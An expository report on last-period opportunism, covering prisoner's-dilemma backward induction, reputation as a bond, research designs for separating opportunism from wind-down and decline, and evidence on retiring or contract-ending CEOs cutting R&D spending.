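# Opportunism Before the End: Field Evidence from Managers, Sellers and Contractors, and What It Predicts for AI Systems

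## What a last period is and why theory predicts defection

In economics and game theory, a last period is the final stretch of a relationship, after which the other side can no longer reward or punish. Suppose a woman who sells lamps through an online marketplace plans to close her shop next month and has one more order to ship. The buyer has paid for a new lamp, but she could send a scratched one that another customer returned and keep the difference. A year ago, sending the scratched lamp would have brought her a bad review, fewer later orders and perhaps the loss of her account. Once she closes the shop, a bad review can't hurt her sales, so she has less to lose by cheating, even though she may be as honest as she was last year.

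Retiring chief executives, governors who cannot run again and contractors whose contracts are about to lapse are in a similar position. AI agents whose operators tell them that a task or deployment is about to end are a newer case.

The seller's horizon is the time she expects to remain in the relationship, here about a month. Defection means taking a private gain at the other side's expense when the other side expected cooperation, as with the scratched lamp. The shadow of the future is the influence that expected later dealings have on conduct today. It may be why people tend to tip better in a local restaurant than in a distant one. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, who ran well-known computer tournaments on the subject in the 1980s, argues that this shadow makes cooperation possible "even among egoists" (Axelrod 2000). Formal models represent it as a number between 0 and 1, which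 is the chance of another round or, equivalently, a discount factor on later payoffs.

### The game in numbers

The standard model here is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The lamp sale fits if the buyer can cheat too, for example by claiming a refund he has no right to. If both players cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

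In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, though both would have earned 3 by cooperating.

Now suppose the same two play ten rounds, and each remembers what the other did. If both cooperate throughout, each earns 30. If both defect throughout, each earns 10. The lamp seller plans to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. If her partner still cooperates in that round, she earns 27 plus 5, or 32, and the partner earns 27.

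The plan works only because she waits. Suppose that her partner cooperates until she crosses him and then defects for good:

| Round of her first defection | Her total over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Never | 30 |
| 10 | 32 |
| 9 | 30 |
| 8 | 28 |
| 5 | 22 |
| 1 | 14 |

A player who defects for the first time gains 2 points in that round (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 points in every remaining round (1 instead of 3). If nine rounds remain, she loses 18 points in total, and if one remains, the loss cancels the gain. In the last round she has no later points to lose, so defecting leaves her 2 points ahead.

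### Reasoning back from the last round

The partner can also foresee defection in the last round, and that puts much more than the last round at risk. David Hume described the shortest version in the eighteenth century, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes. One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Each needs the other's labour. But once the first farmer's corn is in, he will have no reason to help tomorrow. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help today, so both lose their harvests.

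Reasoning of this kind, from the last round to the first, is backward induction. Over ten rounds it goes like this:

1. In round ten there is nothing left to protect. Defecting pays more against a cooperator and more against a defector, so both players defect, whatever happened in the first nine rounds.
2. In round nine both players know that round ten will bring them 1 point each no matter what they do now. Adding that point to 5, 3, 1 and 0 gives 6, 4, 2 and 1. The order has not moved, so defecting is still the better reply to either choice, and both defect.
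3. In round eight the two later rounds bring a fixed 2 points. The payoffs become 7, 5, 3 and 2, and both defect again.
4. The same step repeats through rounds seven to two, with the fixed sum growing by 1 each time.
5. In round one the fixed sum is 9, the payoffs are 14, 12, 10 and 9, and both defect. Each finishes with 10 points.

So two players who could have had 30 each end with 10 each, because both knew they would defect in round ten. Game theorists explain this result with the concept of subgame-perfect equilibrium, a pair of plans in which each is the best reply to the other from every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. When the game has a fixed length that both players know, the only such pair is for both to defect in every round, whatever happened earlier.

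### What the argument takes for granted

Backward induction starts from the last round, so both players have to know which round that is. In practice, a rough upper limit on the number of rounds is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an argument to the contrary, apparently first made by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second, and who will certainly not live a thousand years, cannot have more than a trillion dealings with any one customer, so the induction could begin at the trillionth. But real shopkeepers and customers don't reason in the way this requires. They would have to work out the exact day on which further dealings become too unlikely to matter, and each would have to believe that the other had worked out the same day and believed the same of him.

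Rationality has to be common knowledge too. Both players must be rational, each must know that the other is, each must know that the other knows this, and so on without limit. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson formally modelled how a slight suspicion that the partner might cooperate anyway can make it sensible to cooperate for a while.

An odder difficulty arises if both players have somehow cooperated for nine rounds. In round ten, each must expect defection from someone who has never defected, and it is hard to see why she would. *Backward-Induction Arguments* (2022) defends the induction by reading its assumptions as claims about what the players would do and believe whatever had happened before, but it concedes that not much follows for ordinary, imperfect players.

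Finally, the induction requires that the last round affect nothing but its own payoff. Outside the game this is often false, because people leave with a residual stake, meaning anything they can still gain or lose after the end, such as shares, a pension, a later job or a good reputation. Defecting in round ten can add at most 2 points. If the lamp seller plans to open a furniture shop under the same name in the spring, and a bad final review would lose that shop more than 2 points, she does better to send the new lamp whatever the buyer does. Defection in round ten is then no longer certain, so the induction has no starting point.

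The argument requires so many assumptions that it is not very surprising people do not follow it to its conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in long games of fixed length behave much as they do in games with no stated end, except in the final few rounds.

### Reputation as a bond

Economists studying contracts ran into the same problem. Suing a supplier is slow and expensive, and some promises, such as how a hamburger will taste, are hard for a judge to verify. Firms keep many of these promises anyway.

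Telser (1980), *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, argues that a party stops honoring an agreement if and only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. Present value is what later gains are worth today after a discount for delay. Telser (1987), a book chapter with the same title, explains that no third party decides whether a breach took place or was deliberate. The injured side judges for itself, and all it can do is end the agreement. That is a serious threat to a firm with years of trade ahead of it, but not to somebody who is leaving next month.

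Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked how much a firm must have at risk to keep it from cheating. They considered a good whose quality buyers discover only after paying. They assumed that no court enforces anything and that managers don't value honesty for its own sake. They also assumed that buyers tell each other everything, so a firm that cheats one customer loses them all by the next period.

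Even the threat of losing customers is not enough to keep the firm honest at the ordinary competitive price. That price just covers costs, so the firm loses no profit when customers leave and does better to cheat. The price must exceed the costs that the firm could recover on leaving the trade by enough that the profit lost on future sales outweighs the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler liken the extra to "protection money" and point out that the idea is old. Adam Smith noticed that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than equally skilled workmen because customers trusted them with precious metals.

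Other firms want a share of the extra profit. Buyers would take a lower price as a sign of poor goods, so firms compete by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one particular shop. This spending works as collateral that the firm forfeits if it cheats. A firm's reputation secures its promise in the same way, and is worth only as much as its future trade.

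Klein and Leffler argue in a footnote that if a firm and its customers both know when it will close, no price is high enough to secure quality in the final period, because the firm has no future sales to lose. Buyers realise this and pay only for minimum quality. The period before then becomes the last one that counts, and the same reasoning applies to it and to each earlier period, until nobody makes the high-quality product at all. If buyers know that firms eventually close but not when, a high price may still secure quality. Some buyers will lose out because they buy in a firm's final period, but paying for quality can still be worth it on average.

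When everybody knows the date, the firm in this story deceives nobody, because buyers expect poor goods and pay accordingly. They lose the good product, but no one breaks a promise that anyone believed. The lamp buyer is worse off because only the seller knows about the closure. If this is right, the harm that shows up in complaints and bad reviews should be concentrated in cases where the departing side keeps the date to itself, or where the other side cannot change its terms in time.

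The same logic applies to employment. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, traces its core from work on repeated games in the late 1950s, through these two models of repeat purchase, to Shapiro and Stiglitz's 1984 model, in which high wages induce workers to put in effort. Workers on such wages have a good job to lose, but in the last month before a fixed departure they have very little of it left to lose.

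### Three predictions

Strict backward induction is nearly useless for forecasting behavior in real markets and offices, because it predicts defection from the first round and so cannot predict that conduct will worsen near the end. Telser's comparison of the gain from defecting now with the value of continuing the relationship is more helpful, and it yields three predictions that field data can test.

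Conduct worsens near the end because the gain from cheating on one order stays roughly the same while the future trade it puts at risk shrinks. With the payoffs above, cheating is worthwhile only in round ten. A larger gain makes it worthwhile sooner. If a single large order in round eight offered 9 points instead of 5, the defector would gain 6 points and lose only 4 over the two remaining rounds.

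**Opportunism worsens more when the end is certain.** In theory, even a small doubt about the closing date can keep a seller honest. Suppose the lamp seller thinks she might keep the shop open for another ten rounds. Those rounds would be worth 30 points to her with her good name intact and 10 without it, a difference of 20. A one-in-ten chance of the extra rounds therefore makes protecting her name worth 2 points, exactly what she would gain by defecting in round ten. Any better chance should keep her honest.

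Conduct worsens less in the last period when the person still has a stake that misconduct would endanger. A departing manager has a reason to behave if the company can withdraw her pension for misconduct, but a pension she will receive regardless does not give her one.

The theory does not predict how large the effect is. Klein and Leffler assume that sellers place no value on honesty, to isolate what repeat business could do alone, and nobody thinks that all real sellers are like that. If most of them would send the new lamp regardless, the three predictions could hold and the average effect could still be tiny. Laboratory games cannot settle the size either, because the experimenter usually announces the last round, the sums are small, and the players have no board watching them and no shares that they cannot yet sell. A chief executive two years from retirement has such a board and such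 shares, and the retirement date may move.

Records from real firms, marketplaces and legislatures include these things, but they lack the game's fixed payoffs, so the cause of a bad outcome can be unclear. A seller who ships a scratched lamp in her last month may be cheating. She may also have already let her packer go, or the scratch may be another result of the trouble that is closing the shop.

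## Telling opportunism from orderly wind-down, selection and decline

Horizon opportunism is conduct that worsens because the end is near and that harms others more than it benefits the actor. A seller who has sent out scratched lamps for years is not an example, because the approaching end did not cause her conduct. Showing that the end did cause a seller's conduct to worsen requires comparing what she did in her last month with something nobody can observe, namely what she would have done that month, with the same customers and debts, if she had expected to stay in business.

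Checking the cost condition requires both the seller's gain and the buyer's loss. Suppose that passing off the scratched lamp as new saves the seller 40, and that a new lamp is worth 60 more to the buyer than a scratched one. She gains 40 and he loses 60, so together they are 20 worse off. If the scratch had lowered the lamp's worth to him by only 40, the deception would have transferred 40 from him to her. That would still be defection, and still dishonest, but together they would be no worse off.

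Other writers define opportunism differently. The economist Oliver Williamson defined it as "self-interest seeking with guile". In *An Economic Analysis of Law versus Equity* (2010), the legal scholar Henry Smith objects that this definition requires explaining what guile is and why it is bad. He uses "opportunism" for technically legal conduct that seeks benefits the rules were not meant to give, and adds that these benefits are usually smaller than the costs to others. He treats fraud separately because lawmakers can define it in advance. *Opportunism and Organization Under the Black Flag* uses the word more broadly, for anything members of a firm do for private benefit at other members' expense, including pure transfers.

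This report's definition keeps Smith's cost test but requires what he says is "usually" true. It applies whether or not the conduct is legal, because a neglected machine costs its next owner the same either way. It also doesn't require guile, which is seldom evident in complaint records and maintenance logs.

### A repair that pays back too late

The cost condition matters most in cases where nobody lies. Suppose an operator runs a pumping station under a contract with two years left. A repair that must be made now or never would cost 100 and yield 30 a year for five years, or 150 in all, ignoring discounting. The operator would recover only 60 of his 100 before the contract ends, so he skips it.

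If the station stays in use, whoever takes over loses the 30 a year that the repair would have yielded in the last three years, or 90 in all. The operator saves 40 by skipping it, so the joint loss is 50, which is what the repair would have earned beyond its cost. He would have made the repair with five years left, so this is horizon opportunism. If the owner is going to scrap the station in two years, however, the repair would return only 60 in total and cost 100. Skipping it is then right, and is an example of orderly wind-down, in which spending or effort falls near the end because it would no longer be worthwhile for anyone.

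The years left on the contract change how the loss falls, as long as the station stays in use:

| Years left | Operator recovers | Operator's choice | Operator saves by skipping | Next operator loses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | Repair | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 90 | Skip | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 60 | Skip | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| 1 | 30 | Skip | 70 | 120 | 50 |

With three years left, the next operator could pay the present one 20 to make the repair, and both would gain. The deal fails if nobody knows yet who the next operator will be, or if only the present one knows about the fault. Ayotte, Friedman and Smith, in *A Safety Valve Model of Equity as Anti-opportunism*, likewise treat an information gap between opportunists and everyone else as essential to the problem.

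Operations researchers showed decades ago that an owner can have good reason to cut maintenance before selling a machine. Tapiero (1971), in *Optimal simultaneous replacement and maintenance of a machine with process discontinuities*, quotes a rule that G. L. Thompson derived in *Optimal Maintenance Policy and Sale Date of a Machine*, under which maintenance is worthwhile only if the owner will keep the machine long enough afterwards to recover the money. In the model of *Optimal Maintenance and Sale Age for a Machine Subject to Failure*, where a machine that has broken down can only be junked, the best maintenance rate may stay level or fall over the period of ownership but never rises. A sensible owner would therefore produce a log in which maintenance declines before a sale, so such a log is not evidence of opportunism.

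Unlike the pumping-station operator, Thompson's owner also collects the sale price. If a buyer who understood pumps would pay 90 more for a repaired station, an owner about to sell would get back 150 on a repair costing 100, and would make it. A worthwhile repair may go unmade when the person deciding on it has no share in its later benefits.

### Explanations in which nobody's conduct responds to the end

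Wind-down and opportunism are both responses to a short horizon. The last months can also be bad even when the actor is not responding to the end.

Selection produces a difference when those who leave were already different from those who stay. Suppose a marketplace has 100 sellers. Eighty are careful and get 2 complaints per 100 orders, and twenty are careless and get 10. During the year, ten careful sellers and ten careless ones close their shops. The leavers average 6 complaints per 100 orders and the remaining eighty sellers average 3, though no seller's behavior has changed.

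Selection can also hide opportunism. *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) models voters who can't see whether a politician is competent or trying hard, so they re-elect those who deliver good results. In a simplified version with invented mayors, half of all new mayors are competent. Competent mayors always balance the budget if they work hard, and incompetent mayors never balance it. In their first term, the competent ones work hard to win a second, so 50% of first-term mayors balance the budget, and voters re-elect only those. In their second and last term, they slacken and balance it only 60% of the time. Each re-elected mayor's success rate has fallen from 100% to 60%, but a researcher comparing all first-term mayors with all second-term mayors would find a rise from 50% to 60% and might conclude that final terms improve mayors.

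Reverse causation means that poor results cause the departure. If a board dismisses a manager after two years of falling profits, her last two years look bad because they are the reason she left. *Managerial Succession and Firm Performance* (Huson, Malatesta and Parrino, 2002) found that firms' accounting performance relative to other firms worsens before a change of chief executive and improves afterwards. A manager who neglects the firm on her way out could produce the same pattern. *Financial performance surrounding CEO turnover* (Murphy and Zimmerman, 1993) addresses this ambiguity directly, and its results belong with the evidence on retiring executives.

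Performance can also decline because of age, illness or a failing business, and this decline can last for years. Griliches and Regev (1992), in *Productivity and Firm Turnover in Israeli Industry*, found that firms that later closed were already less productive several years earlier, and called this the "shadow of death". *The Shadow of Death*, a study of Japanese firms, found weaker performance five years before exit.

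Miyakawa, Oikawa and Ueda (2023), in *Misallocation under the Shadow of Death*, traced the decline further back, using a Japanese credit-rating company's data on 0.8 to 0.9 million firms a year. They compared the sales of firms that closed voluntarily, excluding bankruptcies and mergers, with those of surviving firms in the same industry and year. Converted from the paper's logarithms, sales were about 47% of the survivors' level sixteen years before closing, 32% five years before, and 22% in the year before. The sample of closing firms differs somewhat between the earlier and later years, but the decline also appears among firms that had survived at least ten years. Earlier work on US data, which they cite, found the decline only in very small and young establishments.

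Ageing owners might also explain the decline, since an owner nearing retirement may let the business shrink, but the decline remained when Miyakawa and colleagues repeated the analysis without owners over 65. They explain it by firms falling behind competitors. Research costs a firm the same whether it is strong or weak, but the payoff grows with its sales, so a firm that has slipped far enough stops doing research. Its sales then shrink until it closes. In their data, sales when a firm stops research are about four times its sales when it closes, and sales of firms without research fall by about 4% a year relative to the industry, which would put some 35 years between the two events. That figure is rough, but the gap is far too long for a planned closure to explain the cut. In this account, cutting research contributes to the closure, but a researcher who saw only the last few years could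 easily conclude that the coming closure led the owner to cut research.

### Why the last months against the lifetime average is a bad test

Checking whether a departed seller's complaints per order were higher in her last three months than over her whole career is a nearly worthless test for opportunism, even though it is the obvious one and would be easy to run on sellers who left eBay or hosts who left Airbnb.

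Suppose a seller ships 100 orders a month with constant care, and each order has a 2% chance of a complaint. She quits after the first month with five or more complaints, which happens by chance in about one month in twenty. Her last month therefore has at least five complaints, while her earlier months average fewer than two. Her record worsens at the end only because she quits after an unlucky month.

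Trends can also distort a comparison between the final year and the lifetime average. If a seller's complaint rate climbs steadily from 1% in her first year to 5% in her fifth as her eyesight fails, her lifetime average is 3%, and the final year looks like a sharp lapse although it continues the same slope. The comparison can also hide a late rise. A seller who makes many mistakes as a beginner might have a rate of 9% in her first year, 2% in each of the next three, and 4% in the last. Her rate doubled at the end, yet the final year is close to her lifetime average of 3.8%.

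The calendar matters as well. Plenty of people close a shop after the Christmas rush, when parcels arrive late whoever sends them.

### What each explanation predicts

A researcher who has dates, and knows something about what people stood to lose, can do better. Taken alone, each explanation implies a different pattern:

| Explanation | When the change begins | Does it follow news of the end? | Does it vary with residual stake? | Does it appear when outsiders set the end? |
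|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon opportunism | Once the actor knows the end is near and has little left to lose | Yes | Yes, it shrinks if misconduct or neglect would cost the actor something after the end | Yes |
| Orderly wind-down | Once spending can no longer pay back, so earlier for long-lived items | Yes | No, if nothing of value outlasts the end | Yes |
| Selection | Never; the leavers differed from the start | No | Only if people with large stakes differ anyway | No, if the rule removes good and bad alike |
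| Reverse causation | Before anyone has fixed a date | No, the news follows the bad results | No clear pattern | No |
| Plain decline | Gradually, often years ahead | No | No clear pattern | Only as a trend that was already under way |

Opportunism and wind-down differ only in the column on residual stake and in how long before the end the change begins. The pumping station example shows why the stake matters. If the operator receives half of whatever the repair yields after his contract ends, and the station stays in use, he recovers 60 plus 45, or 105, and makes the repair. If the owner is about to scrap the station, the repair yields nothing after the contract ends, so the operator still skips it. So if cuts disappear when the person making them bears part of any later loss, the cuts would probably have caused one.

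"News of the end" has to mean news that reaches the actor. If the lamp seller decides in March to close in June but tells nobody until the last week, her conduct could worsen well before the announcement and still be opportunism. A public announcement also changes how other people behave. Once staff hear that a shop is closing, good packers may leave for other jobs, and parcels may go out badly packed even though the owner is as careful as ever.

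### Research designs and their blind spots

When a law fixes the end date, that date does not depend on results. A mayor in a second and final term leaves on schedule however the city is doing and whether she is well or ill, which rules out reverse causation. Selection is still a problem, because voters decide who reaches a final term. Alt and colleagues address this by comparing officeholders in the same term who can and cannot run again, since both groups have survived the same number of elections. This works if both rules attract the same kind of candidate, but a job that can last eight years may attract abler people than one that must end after four. A mayor also knows her last day from the time she takes office, so researchers can't observe how her conduct changes when she learns it.

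Random assignment removes selection more thoroughly. Suppose a town council decides by lottery which new members serve two years and which serve four. The two groups are alike on average, so a lasting gap in effort comes from the length of the term, but it need not be opportunism. A member with two years may decline to start a three-year project because nobody would finish it, which is wind-down, or because a colleague would finish it and take the credit, in which case the town loses a project it could have had. Dal Bó and Rossi (2011), in *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians*, attribute the lower effort of Argentine legislators randomly assigned shorter terms to similar reasoning, since they had less time to benefit from their work.

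Following the same person over time removes all constant differences between people, such as talent or honesty. This can overturn a result. For example, Cazier (2011), in *Measuring R&D curtailment among short-horizon CEOs*, finds no research cuts before retirement when he tracks the same chief executives over time. But this method doesn't remove the effects of ageing or illness, and people are oldest in their last year at work. A seller who falls ill in spring, sends parcels late and closes in June leaves the same record as one who stopped caring, so we can't distinguish them by comparing each seller's last months with her earlier record.

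For that reason, researchers usually compare leavers with people who stay. Suppose complaints among leavers rise from 2 to 5 per 100 orders in the final quarter, while complaints among stayers rise from 2 to 4 because of a postal strike. The strike accounts for 2 of the 3 extra complaints, leaving 1 that might be related to the exit. This assumes that leavers would otherwise have followed the same path as stayers, which is doubtful because the Japanese firms that were about to close had been losing ground to the survivors for many years. A careful researcher picks stayers whose sales and reviews were moving the same way as the leavers' before the news of the exit, but may still miss a divorce or a bank loan that is about to fall due. Stayers can also take on the leavers' customers and become busier and sloppier, which makes the leavers look better than they were.

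Changes in residual stake give the best evidence of motive, provided the person's own conduct did not cause them. *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* uses an accounting rule adopted in 2004 that would have required firms to record an expense for stock options that executives had received years earlier and could not yet exercise. To avoid the charge, 723 firms let their chief executives' options vest at once, which cut the executives' incentives from unvested shares and options by 78%. Nobody had to retire for these incentives to fall, so age and illness are less likely to confound the results. But the firms chose to speed up vesting, and a board that gives up its hold on an executive's options so readily may be lax in other ways too.

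None of these comparisons measures whether others lost more than the actor gained. To find out, someone has to check after the end what happened to the pumps and what the operator had reason to expect when he skipped the repair. If the owner had told him the station would be scrapped, he did the right thing, even if she later changed her mind and kept it running for another ten years.

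## Retiring chief executives and research spending

Chief executives set their companies' budgets for research and development (R&D), and much of that spending pays off only after they have left. Economists and accountants use the term "CEO horizon problem" for the temptation to cut this spending in an executive's last years in the job. After more than thirty years of study, they still disagree about whether executives give in to it.

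Suppose a chief executive who will retire in two years can start a research project that costs 100 now and brings in 40 a year for five years, beginning in the fourth year. Ignoring discounting, it returns 200. American accounting rules generally make a company charge research against profit in the year it spends the money, so this year's profit falls by 100. If her bonus is 1% of each year's profit, the project costs her 1 now. She would get 2 back if she had ten years left in the job, but with two years left she gets nothing back, so she earns more by turning the project down.

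A factory that costs the same 100 would reduce her bonus much less, because the company spreads the cost over the factory's working life. If the factory lasts twenty years, it takes only 5 a year off profit. An executive who cares about this year's profit should therefore cut research before construction.

Shares give her a reason to approve the project if she has to keep them. If she owns 2% of the company and cannot sell until the project has paid out, she gains 2 from its surplus of 100 and loses 1 of bonus. If she can sell on the day she retires, her gain depends on what buyers know about the project. A buyer who understood it would pay for its surplus in advance, but outsiders usually see the cost of research long before its results. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen explain in *Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2013) that such spending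 can therefore lower the share price at first, and that an executive whose wealth depends on that price may turn down good projects. In this theory, how soon she can sell her shares matters more than how many she owns.

Gibbons and Murphy (1992), in *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, gave reasons to expect chief executives in real companies to cut research spending as they near retirement. Executives' remaining time in office is, on average, short compared with the time many investments take to pay off. Bonuses based on accounting profit are also an important part of a typical executive's pay, and executives respond to them in predictable ways.

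### Research budgets before retirement

In *Executive incentives and the horizon problem*, Dechow and Sloan (1991) found that chief executives in research-intensive industries spent less on R&D in their final years. The cuts were smaller where the executive owned stock in the company. Dechow and Sloan found no evidence that the cuts were linked to poor company performance, and no accompanying fall in investments whose cost companies spread over several years, such as factories. The bonus explanation predicts this pattern. A tired executive, or one whose company was short of cash, would probably have cut construction as well.

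Gibbons and Murphy expected the same result but found the reverse. In their data, spending on research and advertising tended to be largest in a chief executive's final years, which they called surprising. But a record budget can still be a cut relative to trend. If a company's research budget has been rising by 10% a year and the departing executive lets it rise by only 4%, her last budget is the company's largest ever but about 5% smaller than it would otherwise have been. Later writers have sometimes misreported the finding. *CEO Horizon Problem and Managerial Slack in China*, by Fang and colleagues, lists Gibbons and Murphy among the studies that document research cuts by departing executives.

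According to the review in Liu and Liu (2020), *CEO horizon problem and characteristics of board of directors and compensation committee*, Murphy and Zimmerman concluded that poor performance drove the research cuts before departures. Ramanan and Gong, in *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem*, similarly describe the result as research shrinking along with a general decline in performance just before retirement, probably under the same pressures. If so, these companies were saving money and would have cut research even if the executive had been ten years from retirement. This contradicts Dechow and Sloan, who looked for a link with poor performance and found none.

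Cazier attributes the disagreement to research design. He reviewed the earlier studies and found that evidence of cuts came mostly from comparing executives of different ages or with different lengths of time in office. Such comparisons can suggest cuts where no budget has changed. If a 64-year-old runs a paint manufacturer that has always spent 1% of its assets on research, and a 45-year-old runs a chip designer that has always spent 12%, a researcher who compares them will find that research falls with age. Cazier identified two factors that distort the comparisons in a similar way. He tracked the same executives over time in a broad sample of companies from the S&P 1500, an American share index, and found no cuts. An older study by Butler and Newman, which Liu and Liu also cite, compared companies whose chief executives were in their final year with similar companies and found no cuts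 either.

The average effect could be zero even if retiring chief executives are tempted to cut research spending, because boards may counter the temptation. Liu and Liu report that Cheng (2004) found that chief executives approaching retirement tended to receive larger option grants if they raised research spending and smaller ones if they cut it. The link was not significant among executives who had no particular reason to be short-sighted. This suggests that the board committees that set pay anticipated the problem.

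Liu and Liu then asked which boards do this badly. They used 13,606 yearly observations of S&P 1500 firms from 1998 to 2011 and a version of Cazier's model, which marks the last two years before retirement and adjusts for factors such as company size, profitability and the research spending of other firms in the industry. Retiring executives were more likely to cut research where they had more power and where directors had served longer. Liu and Liu argue that a chief executive who also chairs the board can influence the people who judge her, and that directors who stay for decades become friendly with management. They tested six characteristics of boards and executives, so one or two could have appeared to matter by chance. The results do fit with Cheng's evidence, however, and cuts seem to appear where nobody is in a good position to object.

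### Contracts that run out

Many American chief executives have a contract with a fixed end date, which gives researchers a known end point that doesn't depend on age. Xu (2011), in *The costs and benefits of long-term CEO contracts*, collected 3,717 of these contracts and other employment terms from 2,371 companies between 1989 and 2008. Her estimates, as summarized in strategy+business' *How CEO Security Affects Investment Strategies*, adjust for the executive's age and career and for company and industry characteristics. Investment was 8% lower in the second-to-last year of a contract than in the year before, and fell another 9% in the last year, a total fall of about 16%. She also found that executives on five-year contracts spent 20% more on capital projects in their first year than in their last, so most of the decline over a contract seems to come in the final two years.

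Xu tested whether contract length caused the pattern, since a board planning a big building program might give its chief executive a longer contract. She used differences between states' employment laws, which affect how long a contract an executive can get but have little to do with a company's investment plans. Longer contract horizons were still associated with more investment.

Cziraki and Xu (2014), in *CEO Job Security and Risk-Taking*, followed individual executives over the course of their contracts, using 3,954 contracts signed between 1992 and 2008. When an executive's chance of leaving rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), capital spending fell by only about 5% of its own standard deviation, and share prices became slightly less volatile. Shareholder returns and profits did not change.

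These results may not reflect last-period behavior, because a contract's expiry is usually not the end of the relationship. Only 28 of the 3,954 contracts tied their end to the executive's age, and many executives sign again. The final year is therefore more like an evaluation for renewal. The executive is also easier to dismiss then, because ending the contract early costs the company less. Cziraki and Xu give the example of John Mack, who signed a five-year contract with the bank Morgan Stanley in 2005 and earned 45 million dollars in 2006. Dismissing him that year would have cost the bank more than 182 million dollars, compared with 45 million in 2009 at the same pay.

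Xu (2014) reports in *Towards the end of any long term incentive program for CEOs* that current results affect an executive's chance of leaving only in the last two years of the contract, when investment also falls. Cziraki and Xu (2020), in *CEO turnover and volatility under long-term employment contracts*, likewise found that departures depend more on performance when expiry is near. These executives therefore probably cut spending because they have a lot to win or lose at renewal. A retiring executive may cut the same budget because she has nothing left to lose, and the two cuts look alike in the accounts.

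*CEO contractual protection and managerial short-termism* supports the job-security explanation. In its sample, companies whose chief executives had an employment or severance agreement were less likely than other companies to cut research to avoid reporting a fall in earnings. The difference was larger where executives had more reason to worry about their jobs.

### Options that vested at once

The best evidence comes from 723 companies that let their chief executives' stock options vest early to avoid a charge under a new accounting rule. An executive cannot exercise an option until it vests, and she usually loses it if she leaves before then, so unvested options tie her wealth to the company's future.

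The companies chose to speed up vesting, and that choice might have reflected their investment plans. Ladika and Sautner therefore used the date on which each company's financial year ends, which most companies had chosen many years before. The rule took effect in the first financial year that began after 15 June 2005, so companies whose year ended between June and December had to comply earlier than those whose year ended between January and May. The first group was much more likely to speed up vesting in 2005 and the second in 2006, and Ladika and Sautner checked whether each group's investment fell at the same time.

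*Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* reports that executives cut both capital spending and research, by a total of 14 million dollars at the median company. The cuts were larger where the executives' incentives had become more short-term. The companies then reported higher earnings and beat analysts' forecasts more often, and their share prices rose for a while. Over the next year, their chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the shares they received.

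The evidence is firmer for investment as a whole than for research. In the 2014 version of *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, research spending fell, but the fall was not statistically significant at the usual level. Capital spending fell by about 3 million dollars at the median company. Sautner (2016), in *Do top executives behave myopically?*, gave a later figure for capital and research spending together, a fall of 14 million dollars, or 41% of the average investment rate before the rule. That effect is very large, and its direction is probably more reliable than its size.

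Outside pressure seems to limit these cuts. In the 2014 version, they occurred only in industries with little competition, and mainly at companies that few financial analysts followed. A company with strong competitors may lose customers quickly if it stops investing, so an executive there would gain little even in the short run.

The same version contains some of the little direct evidence of harm. Companies that sped up vesting underperformed the stock market by about 14%, adjusted for risk, over the two years after 2005. Ladika and Sautner take this as a sign that the cuts eventually hurt shareholders, though the loss seems large for cuts of that size to have caused alone.

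Early vesting also meant that chief executives gave up less money by leaving. Sautner reports that voluntary departures of chief executives at these companies rose from 6.9% to 11%. Ladika and Sautner add that the typical departing executive was in their mid-50s and that many went on to serve on corporate boards or work in private equity. They cut spending even though most were not ending their careers and still had reputations to protect.

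### Cuts that may have been right

A lower research budget harms a company only if the lost projects were worth their cost. Executives sometimes keep favorite projects alive for too long, and one who is about to retire has less reason to protect them.

Aktas, Boone and colleagues (2019), in *Reductions in CEO Career Horizons and Corporate Policies*, studied executives whose career horizons shortened for private reasons. They searched news reports from 1992 to 2015 for chief executives of American companies who had become seriously ill, or who had a close relative become seriously ill or die. They found 60 cases in which the executive stayed in office afterwards, and confirmed that these executives left sooner than others. They then compared each company with others of similar size, profitability and market valuation.

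After the event, research spending fell by 0.75% of assets relative to the comparison companies, from an average of 6.52%. Capital spending also fell, and companies paid more cash to shareholders. But profits and share prices improved, and the executives did not manipulate earnings more or raise their own pay. Aktas and colleagues conclude that the cuts removed waste. In this report's terms, such cuts would be an orderly wind-down or simply good management.

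The sample weakens that conclusion. Sixty cases is a small number, and Aktas and colleagues had to drop 16 executives whom companies replaced within a year, because they could not observe their behavior afterwards. Those executives had the shortest horizons, so any last-period behavior would probably be strongest among them. The improvement in performance also came mainly from executives who, before the shock, could expect many more years in office.

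Patents show a similar pattern. Xu reports that companies whose executives have plenty of time left on their contracts hire new inventors, enter a wider range of technologies and produce patents that are later cited more often, though the quality of those patents also varies more. Near expiry, the companies concentrate on their most promising technologies and do less fundamental research. She argues that this need not be short-sighted, since pressure can force an executive to drop unproductive projects. *CEO Contract Horizon and Innovation* gives more reason for concern. Its estimates, which use a regulation that limited contract length, show that an extra year of contract leads to better innovation, partly because executives put more money into exploratory research.

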